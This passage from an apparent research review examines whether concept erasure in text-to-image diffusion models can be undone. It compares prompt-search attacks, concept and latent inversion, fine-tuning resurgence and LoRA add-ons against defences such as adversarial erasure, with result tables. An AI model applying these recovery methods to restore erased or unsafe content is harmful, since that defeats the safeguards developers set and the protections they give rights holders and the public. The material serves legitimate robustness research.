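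Prompting4Debugging uses the original model as a guide. The original receives the target's name, and the program looks for text *y* that makes the erased model predict the same noise:

$$\min_{y}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_y)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) describes optimised-prompt attacks in general as reducing this difference between the two models. UnlearnDiffAtk can work without the original model. It takes a picture of the target and searches for text that helps the erased model predict the noise added to the picture. This is the same objective as concept inversion, but it optimises real pieces of text instead of free numbers. Ring-A-Bell doesn't use the erased model at all. It compares the embeddings of prompts with and without the target to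 find the direction that represents the target, then searches for text whose embedding lies in that direction. An attacker could therefore try the result on a service whose weights he has never seen.

Two papers by the same group provide the fullest recent comparison. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the text searches on many erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds results for ordinary prompts and concept inversion. The table gives the share of attempts in which a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style.

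| Model | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 60% |
| ESD | 2% | 6% | 30% | 32% | 8% |
| MACE | 4% | 4% | 42% | 56% | 26% |
| Ablating Concepts | 12% | 14% | 68% | 77% | 14% |
| RECE | 18% | 20% | 62% | 64% | 40% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

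RECE extends UCE by repeatedly finding embeddings that still produce the target and erasing those too. AdvUnlearn and STEREO use attacks during training.

Ring-A-Bell did barely better than ordinary prompts on erased models. The two searches that use the erased model's weights did much better, recovering the style in 30% to 77% of attempts on the first four erased models. Access to the weights therefore helps an attacker a great deal, even when the resulting attack is only text.

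Concept inversion did worse than UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD, even though the embeddings it can choose from include everything that text can express. It succeeded only 60% of the time even on the original model, well below the rate for the artist's name. This version of the attack was evidently not finding the best embeddings, so its low score on ESD is weak evidence that ESD is safe. On AdvUnlearn, concept inversion recovered the style in 44% of attempts, while text attacks almost never did. A defence that works against text prompts can therefore still fail against embeddings that match no existing word.

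Recovery rates for objects varied just as widely. The TINA+ experiments covered churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench, a kind of fish. Averaged over the four, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was over 99% on Forget-Me-Not, about 50% on ESD and 6% on STEREO. Ring-A-Bell's was 7.5% on ESD and zero on STEREO.

Few of these tests include characters. Chatthee and colleagues erased Mickey Mouse and R2-D2, but they attacked only a model with a different kind of erasure target. Celebrities may be the closest comparison, since they are also particular individuals with a recognisable look. Xiang and colleagues erased three celebrities with ESD, and UnlearnDiffAtk recovered each in at least 92% of attempts. After erasure with STEREO, none of the five text attacks they tried recovered any of the three.

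### Starting from the right noise

A diffusion model generates each picture from a prompt and a starting latent of random noise, and someone who runs the model can choose that latent. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) searched for starting latents that would make an erased model produce given pictures of the erased target.

This is possible because some samplers are deterministic, so that a given latent and prompt always lead to the same picture. Such a sampler can in principle run backward, from the finished picture to its starting noise. Each backward step has the form

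$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

where *a*t and *b*t are known numbers. The difficulty is that *z*t appears on both sides, since the network needs the noisier latent as input before anyone knows what it is. The usual shortcut is to use the previous latent instead, which introduces a small error at each step. Rusanovsky and colleagues used a method that refines the guess several times per step.

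The researchers tested nine erasure methods on six targets. A detector recognised a church in 96% of the reconstructions from the original model, and in 96% from each of the seven models from which churches had been erased. For Van Gogh's style, the figure was 88% for the original and for all six erased models. More than one latent could also produce each picture. When the researchers started the search from ten unrelated photographs, they found ten well-separated latents that all gave roughly the same picture, so blocking a single latent would achieve little.

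Rusanovsky and colleagues also asked whether these latents were ones that a sampler might plausibly draw. For a latent with *k* numbers, the negative logarithm of its probability density under the sampler's noise distribution is

$$-\log p(z_T)=\frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi)+\frac{1}{2}\lVert z_T\rVert^2$$

With *k* = 16,384, random noise scores about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. One church picture, inverted through a model from which churches had supposedly been erased, scored 23,050, which is unusual but not extremely so. To compare whole sets of pictures, the researchers measured how far the target's latents lay from the normal range for random noise and divided by the same distance for everyday photographs. A high ratio would mean that erasure had made the target's latents unlikely. The highest ratio in the main test was about 2.5, for parachutes after ESD, but the ratio for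 parachutes was already 2.2 in the original model.

These results are less alarming than they first appear. The formula depends on the latent only through its length, so a latent can count as likely without looking random in any other way. A normal score also doesn't mean that anyone will draw that latent by chance. Ordinary sampling already tests how often random noise produces the target, and for most of these models it rarely does. An attacker also needs the picture before he can search for its latent, so he gains nothing if the search only returns the Mario he started with.

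The remaining claim is that a model that can reproduce a church this well must still contain information about what churches look like. The erased and original models scored almost identically, but we would expect the same result from a test that can't detect such information at all. To check whether inversion could reproduce any picture equally well, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church picture into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result. The reconstruction was much worse, with a typical pixel error of about 18% of the brightness range, compared with 5% for the intact picture. The latent's score rose to 23,890, about seven standard deviations above normal. Inversion therefore doesn't reproduce every picture equally well. But a shuffled picture is unlike any photograph, so the check doesn't establish that the model contained information about churches in particular.

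Xiang and colleagues found a more damaging result in the TINA+ experiments. When they replaced the trained network with one that had random weights, and so contained no information about any subject, inversion still produced recognisable pictures of a celebrity.

The backward step suggests how this could happen. If a network predicts almost no noise, the second term nearly vanishes and each step just multiplies the latent by a number slightly below one. The supposed starting noise is then a faint copy of the picture, and running the sampler forward restores it. The measurements fit this explanation. As a latent moves from picture to noise, its squared length should follow

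$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t\rVert^2=\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,k$$

where *ᾱ*t falls from one to nearly zero. For a typical picture, this means that the length grows. In the random network it shrank. The ratio used by Rusanovsky and colleagues would probably have missed the problem, because everyday photographs would shrink in the same way and the ratio would stay near one.

TINA+ is an inversion method designed to exclude such false recoveries. It uses an empty prompt, so the result can't depend on what the model does with text, and it refines each step until the two sides of the backward equation agree. It also penalises any latent whose squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below the expected value. With this penalty, the reconstructions from the random network got worse, and a detector no longer recognised the celebrity in the examples Xiang and colleagues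 show.

Trained models still failed the stricter test. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 76% of attempts on the original model, 60% on ESD and 46% on STEREO. On STEREO it recovered the four kinds of object in 66% to 80% of attempts, while no text search exceeded 10%. TINA+ scored 94%, 46% and 64% on the three celebrities erased with STEREO, for whom every text attack had scored zero.

A random network is a weak control, though, because it can't draw anything. An erased model can still draw thousands of other subjects competently, and that general ability may be enough to reproduce a picture of something that wasn't in its training data. A better control would be a good image model trained without the target.

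VisualErase, the group's own erasure method, trains the model on pairs of pictures, such as a Van Gogh and a realistic version of the same scene, so that denoising the first leads to the second. TINA+ then recovered the style in none of its attempts, although the model's general image quality stayed close to the original's. A model's general ability to make images is therefore not enough for TINA+ to succeed. But when Xiang and colleagues trained only the predictions that use a prompt, TINA+ still succeeded 66% of the time. When they trained only those for the empty prompt, which TINA+ uses, it succeeded 2% of the time. Its failure against the full method may therefore mean that the model has lost Van Gogh's style, or only that TINA+ can no longer recover the style through the empty prompt.

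### Removed, or only avoided?

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an edit can stop a model from drawing a target. It can interfere with the process that steers the model toward the target, so that the model avoids the target but can still draw it. Or it can make the target less likely even without a prompt, so that the model loses the ability to draw it. No single attack can settle which has happened, so they combined several tests that give the model different kinds of help to produce the target.

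In the diffusion completion test, the erased model finishes a picture that the original model began. A model that merely avoids churches should be able to finish a picture of one. In noise-based probing, the tester gives the model only the target's name, adds extra noise after each denoising step, repeats this at several noise strengths and keeps the picture that best matches the name. The extra noise can move the latent off the path along which the edited model avoids the target.

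The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target, averaged over ten kinds of object and three art styles, and how often it recognised unrelated subjects. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to do badly on the target. The task vector method trains a copy to draw the target more often, then shifts the original model's weights in the opposite direction to the copy's changes.

| Method | Textual inversion | Completion after 5 of 50 steps | Completion after 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated subjects |
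|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD substantially fail all of these tests, which is good evidence of avoidance. The extra-noise test is especially strong evidence because it uses the plain name and no pictures of the target. Having several tries explains some of its success, but not necessarily all. Lu and colleagues also compared ordinary samplers. The deterministic sampler that developers normally use for these models produced the target close to 0% of the time, while a standard sampler that adds randomness produced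 it in 13% to 20% of cases on ESD and UCE. If they again kept the best of several pictures, extra tries would explain part of this gap too. Still, anyone with a downloaded model can switch samplers quickly, without intending an attack.

The three methods at the bottom of the table seem to have removed more of the target. They also did more general damage, which would make a model worse at drawing the target too, but that can't be the whole explanation because the gradient-ascent model's loss was mostly specific to the target. When the original model had already completed ten steps toward the target, the gradient-ascent model finished drawing it in only 3.2% of cases, though it still drew recognisable unrelated subjects about half the time.

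Even so, the results for these methods varied with the test. STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model did ten steps instead of five. The task vector model resisted textual inversion but filled in recognisable parts of *The Starry Night* when given the painting with a section missing. Extra noise sometimes made STEREO or the gradient-ascent model produce a church after both textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed to. RECE would have looked robust to a developer who ran only UnlearnDiffAtk, which recovered the target 7.2% of the time.

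Two of the other tests are harder to interpret. In the test with missing sections, the classifier recognised the target in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures for every method, but it was applied to the whole picture, most of which was real. In the final version of their study, Lu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise the target in partly denoised latents and used it to steer the erased model. This recovered traces of the target from models that had resisted other tests. But the classifier had learned what the target looks like, so the test supplies some of the knowledge it is meant to detect in the erased model.

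The images a model draws in place of the target offer another clue. As Lu and colleagues strengthened the erasure, models erased with gradient ascent or the task vector method tended to settle on one neighbouring subject, while those erased with ESD drew varied pictures. They interpret the single replacement as a sign that guidance still points toward the target but the model can no longer draw it. But avoidance can also produce consistent replacements, as they acknowledge, and Ablating Concepts does so by design.

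Lu and colleagues generated more than 100,000 pictures and concluded that most existing methods rely on avoidance. For the older methods, the evidence from invented words, text searches, completion and noise all supports this conclusion, and there is little reason to expect Mario to be an exception. Avoidance may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only text, because customers can't supply embeddings or latents. If the model is open, anyone willing to run a search could still recover the character.

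Removal is harder to establish. A capable model may be able to reproduce a picture of almost anything from a suitable latent, including subjects it has never seen, so Lu and colleagues' ideal of a model that can't produce the target under any circumstances may be unattainable. A more realistic standard would be that Mario is as hard to recover from the erased model as from an equally good model that never learned him. Among the experiments here, only Pham and colleagues' include that comparison, in small controls.

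## Does erasure survive further training?

Many people who download an open model fine-tune it, usually to add something new, such as a product, a drawing style or their own dog. If the developer erased Mario before publishing the weights, that training could restore the model's ability to generate him. How surprising this would be depends on whether the training pictures show Mario himself, related subjects such as Luigi, or unrelated subjects such as garden furniture. Someone who trains a model on Luigi or garden furniture may not want to restore Mario, and may not notice that the model can generate him again.

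### Training on the target

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether fine-tuning could reverse ESD and UCE. They erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the erased models in two ways. One was DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject from a small set of pictures. It ties the pictures to an invented word, and it also trains on the broader category so that the model doesn't forget what other members look like. This took 500 steps. The other, ESD-Attack, took about 200 steps and reverses the sign in ESD's formula, so that the model learns to predict

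$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,r)+\gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

where *c* is the target, *r* a more general concept ("building" for a church) and *γ* the strength. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target, averaged over the ten objects.

| Method | Original model | Erased | After DreamBooth | After ESD-Attack |
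|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Liu and Zhang timed the recovery of one object, the cassette player, and both attacks finished in under seven minutes on a single graphics card.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because DreamBooth is designed to teach models subjects they have never seen and would probably have worked on a model that had never learned the target. In one case, it clearly added to what the original model could do. After DreamBooth, the UCE model drew a recognisable chain saw 98.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the original model.

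A different problem with ESD-Attack is that the predictions in its formula may have come from the original model. Liu and Zhang write *θ* for the weights behind those predictions and *θ*′ for the erased weights, but they also describe the signals as internal to the erased model. After ESD, a model's prediction for "church" points away from churches, so strengthening it should push the picture further away. The almost complete recovery is easier to explain if the original model supplied the predictions, in which case the attack copied the target from a model that still had it.

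A fair test would compare relearning a concept with learning it for the first time. Suppose a developer trains two equally good models, one on all the data and one on the same data without Mario, and erases Mario from the first. A tester then fine-tunes both on the same pictures of Mario, with the same settings, and counts the steps until a detector recognises him in half of the images each model generates. If both models need 500 steps, there is no sign that the erased model retained anything. If the erased model needs only 50, it most likely retained some of what it had learned about Mario before the erasure. Training a large image model twice is expensive, which may be why Liu and Zhang had no such control.

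Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made this comparison with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. They trained networks to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten classes, then tried to make them forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Forgetting met their standard if further training raised a treated network's accuracy on those 500 pictures no more than it did for a network that had never seen them. Both kinds of network started at roughly 50% on the 500, because they could still recognise ordinary aeroplanes. After further training on only the remaining pictures, several of the treated networks rose to nearly 100%, while the network that had never seen the 500 stayed near 50%.

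The test needed unusual pictures. When Siddiqui and colleagues used typical aeroplanes, the network that had never seen them classified them almost perfectly, so the test couldn't distinguish remembering from guessing well. A similar problem would arise with a character made of common parts. The experiment also tested recognition of particular photographs, which is a different task from drawing a character.

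### Training on something else

The control matters less when the training pictures don't show the target, because a model that has never seen Iron Man is very unlikely to learn to draw him from pictures of Gandalf. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call the return of a target after such training "concept resurgence". They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained each erased model for 1,000 steps, mostly with LoRA.

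For celebrities, they erased 100 people and then trained the model on 250 pictures of ten others. For characters, they erased Iron Man and trained on nine others, including Luigi, SpongeBob and Gandalf. For objects, they erased cars, ships and birds together and trained on trout, roses, oak trees and the like, which are about as unrelated to the erased targets as anything in these experiments. The table shows how often a detector recognised the target before and after this training, for five of the methods. EraseDiff fine-tunes the model to ignore the target's name, and Scissorhands finds the weights that matter most for the target and retrains them.

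| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

Iron Man came back much less often than the celebrities or objects, but the character test was small. Its rates are all multiples of 1/30, so 10% may mean only three pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues also don't report how often the original model drew a recognisable Iron Man, which would be the ceiling for these rates. They tested only one character because erasing more than one badly damaged the other characters, which is a problem for a developer who needs to erase many.

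After MACE had erased ten celebrities, just 20 steps of further training raised the recognition rate to 12%, and training on only 50 pictures for the full 1,000 steps raised it to 16%. In fewer than 1% of the test prompts, an erased object appeared after training when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car instead of an aeroplane.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, trained erased models on ten subjects in turn, with 50 pictures of each and eight passes through them. When the erased target was a golf ball, the subjects ranged from a golf club to a piano keyboard. A few golf balls in the background would have spoiled the experiment, so the researchers used negative prompts when they generated the training pictures and removed any in which a classifier found the target.

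After further training, the share of pictures in which the classifier recognised golf balls rose from 0% to 54% with ESD, 0% to 15% with MACE and 1% to 11% with UCE. For Pikachu, which the classifier recognised in all of the original model's pictures, the share rose from 0% to 39% with ESD, 3% to 24% with MACE and 0% to 2% with UCE. UCE did worse on Van Gogh's style, which appeared in 31% of pictures before the training and 53% after.

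After training on only four of the ten subjects, ESD was producing golf balls in 34% of pictures. *The Illusion of Unlearning* contradicts itself about which four these were, since one passage puts the subjects least similar to golf balls first and another puts the most similar first. The golf balls may therefore have come back after training on yoga mats and pianos, or after training on golf clubs and tees.

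The source of the training pictures probably matters too. In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed the erasure of Van Gogh's style by ESD, Ablating Concepts and EraseDiff in about 400 training steps, without using any pictures in that style. But they generated the training pictures with the original model, and training on a model's pictures may pull the weights back toward that model more strongly than training on ordinary photographs would. In their experiments with small models, real pictures from outside the original training set generally brought back less of the target than the original training pictures did. Siddiqui and colleagues noticed the same difference in classifiers. A hobbyist who trains on new photographs may therefore see less resurgence than in these tests.

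### Why the target comes back

Yuan and colleagues attribute the return to how little erasure moves the weights. The original training brought the weights to a point *θ** where the loss on ordinary pictures was low and the model could draw Mario. Erasure moves them only a short way from *θ**, because the model still has to draw everything else. Later training lowers the ordinary loss again by moving the weights toward the nearest low point, which is *θ**.

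A rough calculation shows when this would happen. Let *δ* be the displacement caused by erasure, and suppose that *θ** is also a good point for the new training pictures. Near *θ**, the extra loss on those pictures is about ½*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, where the matrix *H* describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. After *k* training steps of size *a*, the remaining displacement is

$$\delta_k=(I-aH)^k\,\delta_0$$

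Further training quickly shrinks the change that erasure made to the model's weights in directions that strongly affect the new pictures, and leaves it unchanged in directions that don't affect them. Training on pictures of Gandalf can therefore undo the erasure of Mario to the extent that the erasure also made the model slightly worse at drawing Gandalf.

This may be why UCE survives further training so well. In the worked example above, UCE changed what a matrix does to Mario's name and left other inputs alone. Training on a prompt changes such a matrix only in the direction of that prompt's embedding, so the edit stays intact if that embedding is at right angles to the name's. ESD trains on whole prompts, including the markers that begin and end every prompt, so its changes probably overlap more with other requests. Suriyakumar and colleagues likewise attribute UCE's stability to its narrow,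 direct edit. But such a narrow edit also leaves descriptions of Mario untouched, so the model can still draw him from a description even if the edit survives further training.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a theorem about overlap, for a simplified model that is just one matrix. If *C* is the set of directions that represent the target and *S* the set that the new training affects, the part of the gradient that lies in *C* satisfies

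$$\lVert P_C\nabla L_t\rVert \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(S,C)}$$

where *P*C keeps only the part in *C*, *α*t falls as the noise increases, and *γ* measures the overlap between *S* and *C*. They conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. But *γ* is a smallest eigenvalue, so it measures the overlap of whichever direction overlaps least. If the new training affects even one direction that has nothing to do with the target, *γ* is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The idea is plausible, but the proof does not establish it for realistic training.

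Siddiqui and colleagues provide better evidence. They measured how far each forgetting method had moved the weights and found that methods that moved them further generally resisted relearning better. They also mixed the weights of the original and treated networks in varying proportions and tested the mixtures. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original and the network retrained from scratch, but not between the original and networks treated with easily reversed methods.

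They then tested the explanation by deliberately moving the weights. One method added random noise to every weight and repaired the damage by training on the pictures the network was meant to keep. Another directly rewarded distance from the original weights. Both made relearning much harder. A third method created a ridge but moved the weights less, and it was less effective. Distance therefore seems to predict resistance to relearning better than the ridge does. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

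UCE presumably moves the weights only a short way, so distance can't fully explain whether erasure survives further training in image models. The deciding factor may be whether undoing the change would lower the loss in later training.

### Add-ons

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes fine-tuning cheap enough for hobbyists. It leaves a weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

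$$W'=W+BA$$

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If *B* is 8 columns wide and *A* is 8 rows high, together they contain only 16,000. Their maker can save them in a small file and share it separately from the model. People openly exchange such files for particular characters, so a user who wants Mario may only have to download one and load it. He doesn't need any pictures, training or knowledge of how the developer erased Mario.

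An add-on can restore the character without undoing the erasure. It contributes *BA* times the input, whatever the developer did to *W*, and its maker can attach the character to a new word that the developer never erased. It would also work on a model trained without any pictures of Mario, which limits what erasure can achieve for an open model. Liu and Zhang describe a paradox in which some researchers try to remove subjects from models while others make it easier to add them. A model that readily learns a user's own cartoon character will probably learn Mario too.

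A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse to load add-ons or to fine-tune the model for customers. If it does offer fine-tuning, it can check the training pictures for Mario, but harmless pictures that happen to bring him back would pass the check. The company's own updates carry the same risk, so it would need to repeat its tests for Mario after each one. For open models, Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer or the user is responsible when harmless training removes a safeguard, but do not answer.

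### Making erasure last

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) found that models relearned erased targets under malicious fine-tuning, even when the erasure method was designed to withstand adversarial prompts. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also undo the removal of unsafe content. They propose a more durable method, ResAlign. Kim and Qi describe an earlier method, IMMA, which changes the weights in advance to make unauthorised fine-tuning less effective.

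Another approach is to simulate the attacker's fine-tuning during erasure and adjust the weights so that the simulated attack fails. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), developed for language models, works this way. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied it to their image classifiers, it added no resistance.

Yuan and colleagues instead try to give the weights a new place to settle. Their method, DiMUM, pairs prompts for the target with pictures of something else and trains on them with the ordinary loss:

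$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\in D_r}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\in D'}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

DiMUM trains the model on pictures to keep, with their own captions (*D*r), and on mismatched pairs (*D*′), with *β* setting the balance between them. To erase Van Gogh, it pairs his name with abstract pictures. Ablating Concepts is similar, but it trains the model to match another of the model's own predictions, while DiMUM trains it to match the noise actually added to the picture. Later fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as DiMUM, so it should be less likely to move the weights back.

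For each erasure duration, the table shows the highest rate at which Van Gogh's style reappeared during 10,000 steps of training on other styles. SalUn, like Scissorhands, retrains selected weights.

| Method | 1,000 erasure steps | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| ESD | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% | 9% |
| DiMUM | 17% | 2% | 1% |

The classifier counted a picture as a Van Gogh if his style was among its three best guesses, so these rates are somewhat high. The comparison between methods is still clear, and longer erasure helped SalUn almost as much as a better method would have. But longer erasure takes more training, and 5,000 steps is a quarter of the 20,000 the model originally took to learn the styles. After 5,000 steps, DiMUM's pictures were also further from the real ones than SalUn's were, with a distance score (FID, where lower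 is better) of 48.1 against 41.0.

DiMUM also left more of the target behind in some tests on small models. After 20,000 steps of erasure and up to 60,000 of further training on the original pictures of other classes, aeroplanes came back in at most 2.8% of pictures but cats in 25.2%. Yuan and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone trains either model on pictures of the target itself, as the maker of a Mario add-on would.

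## Can erasure be made to resist attack, and at what cost?

Attacks such as concept inversion search for an input that makes an erased model draw the target again. A developer can run a similar search during erasure and train the model on whatever it finds. This approach, adversarial erasure, is a two-level problem with a search inside the training:

$$\min_\theta\;\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c+\delta^*)-\epsilon_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2+\lambda K(\theta),\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\rho}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c+\delta)\rVert^2$$

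Here *c* is the embedding of the target's name, and *δ* is a change to it that moves each number by at most *ρ*. The inner problem, on the right, finds the change that best helps the current model predict the noise in a picture of the target. The outer problem, on the left, trains the model to make a harmless prediction, *ε*goal, when given that changed embedding. *K* measures damage to the images the model should still produce, and *λ* sets the weight of that damage.

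### One round of adversarial erasure

*R.A.C.E*, by Kim, Min and Yang, adds such a search to ESD and leaves out *K*. Suppose the target is Mario. The training program picks a random time step and partly denoises a latent with "Mario" as the prompt. It fills *δ* with random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, then moves each number several times, by 0.025 each time, in the direction that lowers the prediction error, while keeping it within that range. The result is an embedding close to that of "Mario" that the current model may still turn into an image of Mario.

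The program then updates the weights once to move the prediction for this embedding toward ESD's goal, which a frozen copy of the original model computes from the plain name. The next round searches again from fresh noise. Earlier attacks searched over many time steps, which would be too slow to repeat at every update, but Kim and colleagues found that a search at a single time step could revive an erased target.

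RACE made attacks much less successful for one target, but helped less for others. UnlearnDiffAtk, the text search that uses the erased model's weights, recovered Van Gogh's style in 36% of attempts on ESD and 4% on RACE. The rate fell only from 68% to 38% for churches and from 60% to 38% for parachutes.

### Where to search

RACE searches only a small box around the name's embedding, and a description of Mario can lie well outside it. RECE, which extends UCE, doesn't restrict its search to such a box. After each edit, it calculates the embedding that makes the new cross-attention matrices produce the closest match to the output the name used to give. It then adds that embedding to the list of targets and edits again.

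In the worked example of UCE, the name originally gave the output (1, 0), and the edit changed the output for the name but not for the description *e*₃. The shortest embedding that still gives (1, 0) after the edit is almost exactly 1.11*e*₃ − 0.12*e*₂, which has a cosine of 0.99 with the description. One round of searching therefore finds the gap that the first edit left. A real character has many such descriptions, though, and some overlap with things the model should keep.

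Other methods differ in what they search for and which part of the model they change. AdvUnlearn trains on adversarial prompts in place of the target's name, and mainly changes the text encoder. STEREO alternates between finding new words for the target and erasing them, then removes everything it has found in a final round of fine-tuning. Receler leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains small extra modules against learned prompts. *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents CPE, which also trains extra modules.

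Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that most of these searches drift away from the target's meaning. Their method, S-GRACE, has a language model list words related to the target and starts each search from a random combination of them. The search then minimises

$$\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')\rVert^2+\lVert T_\theta(c')-T(p)\rVert^2$$

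where *c*′ is the adversarial input, *p* the target's name, *T* the original text encoder and *T*θ the edited one. The second term keeps the search near the target's meaning. S-GRACE changes only the text encoder and uses 32 adversarial inputs, against 1,000 for AdvUnlearn. The table gives the success rates of UnlearnDiffAtk in Yin and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | What training changes | Church | Parachute | Tench |
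|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoising network | 68% | 60% | 42% |
| RECE | Cross-attention matrices | 54% | 40% | 10% |
| RACE | Denoising network | 38% | 38% | 14% |
| CPE | Extra modules | 24% | 38% | 22% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 6% | 14% | 8% |
| Receler | Extra modules | 6% | 36% | 6% |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 4% | 0% | 2% |

In the search for Van Gogh, the attack succeeded 66% of the time when it started at random and 2% of the time when it started from related words.

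The explanation for this is less convincing than the result. Yin and colleagues measured how far each method's adversarial inputs lay from a set of 200 prompts about the target, and concluded that closer inputs give better erasure. But for churches, RACE's and Receler's inputs were equally far away (205 units), and the attack succeeded 38% of the time on one and 6% on the other. For Van Gogh, Receler's inputs were the farthest, yet the attack never succeeded.

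Experiments with S-GRACE also show how easily a model can pass an attack test by losing the ability to follow prompts. S-GRACE has two terms that limit how much the edit changes the encoder's output. Without either one, the attack success rate was 0% for every target tried, but the FID (lower is better) rose from about 14–16 to between 87 and 183.

### Choosing what to train toward

The outer problem's goal matters as well as the search. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) keep ESD's formula for the goal but steer the model away from a learned embedding *c*′ instead of the embedding of the concept's name. They adjust *c*′ so that the original model's prediction for it is close to both that model's prediction for the name and the edited model's current one. They believe this puts *c*′ near the centre of a family of related words, so steering away from it weakens the whole family.

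To limit damage, AEGIS penalises the distance between the edited weights *θ* and the original weights *θ**. If *g*e is the gradient of the erasing loss and *g*r = *θ* − *θ** that of the penalty, the two conflict when the erasing step would carry the weights farther from the original. In that case AEGIS uses

$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

At *ω* = 1, this step is perpendicular to the line back to the original weights, so a small step leaves the distance to them almost unchanged. AEGIS starts with a small *ω* to let erasure proceed and raises it later. It requires no pictures or prompts about other subjects, which avoids the risk that such data teach the target again.

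In Li and colleagues' tests, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 12% of the time for Van Gogh and 6% for churches. However, staying close to the original weights could make erasure easier to undo. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, the methods that changed the weights least were generally the easiest to reverse by further training. AEGIS may therefore resist prompts better than it resists fine-tuning.

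### Defences without an adversarial search

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, get some robustness without searching for attacks. Their method, HiRM, changes only the first block of the text encoder, but chooses those changes to push the last block's output for the target's name toward either a random direction or the output for a replacement concept. The first block holds features that many subjects share, and an earlier version that targeted the first block's output badly damaged other pictures.

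The table compares the replacement version with results Lee and colleagues took from Lu and colleagues' study. In the completion test, the original model runs the first five of fifty denoising steps.

| Method | Target after completion | Target with extra noise | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| HiRM | 9.4% | 7.0% | 81.1% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

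Attacks recovered far less of the target from HiRM than from UCE. They recovered even less from the two most robust methods, but those methods did much more damage than HiRM. Only the HiRM figures come from a new run, so differences of a few points may be due to the setup.

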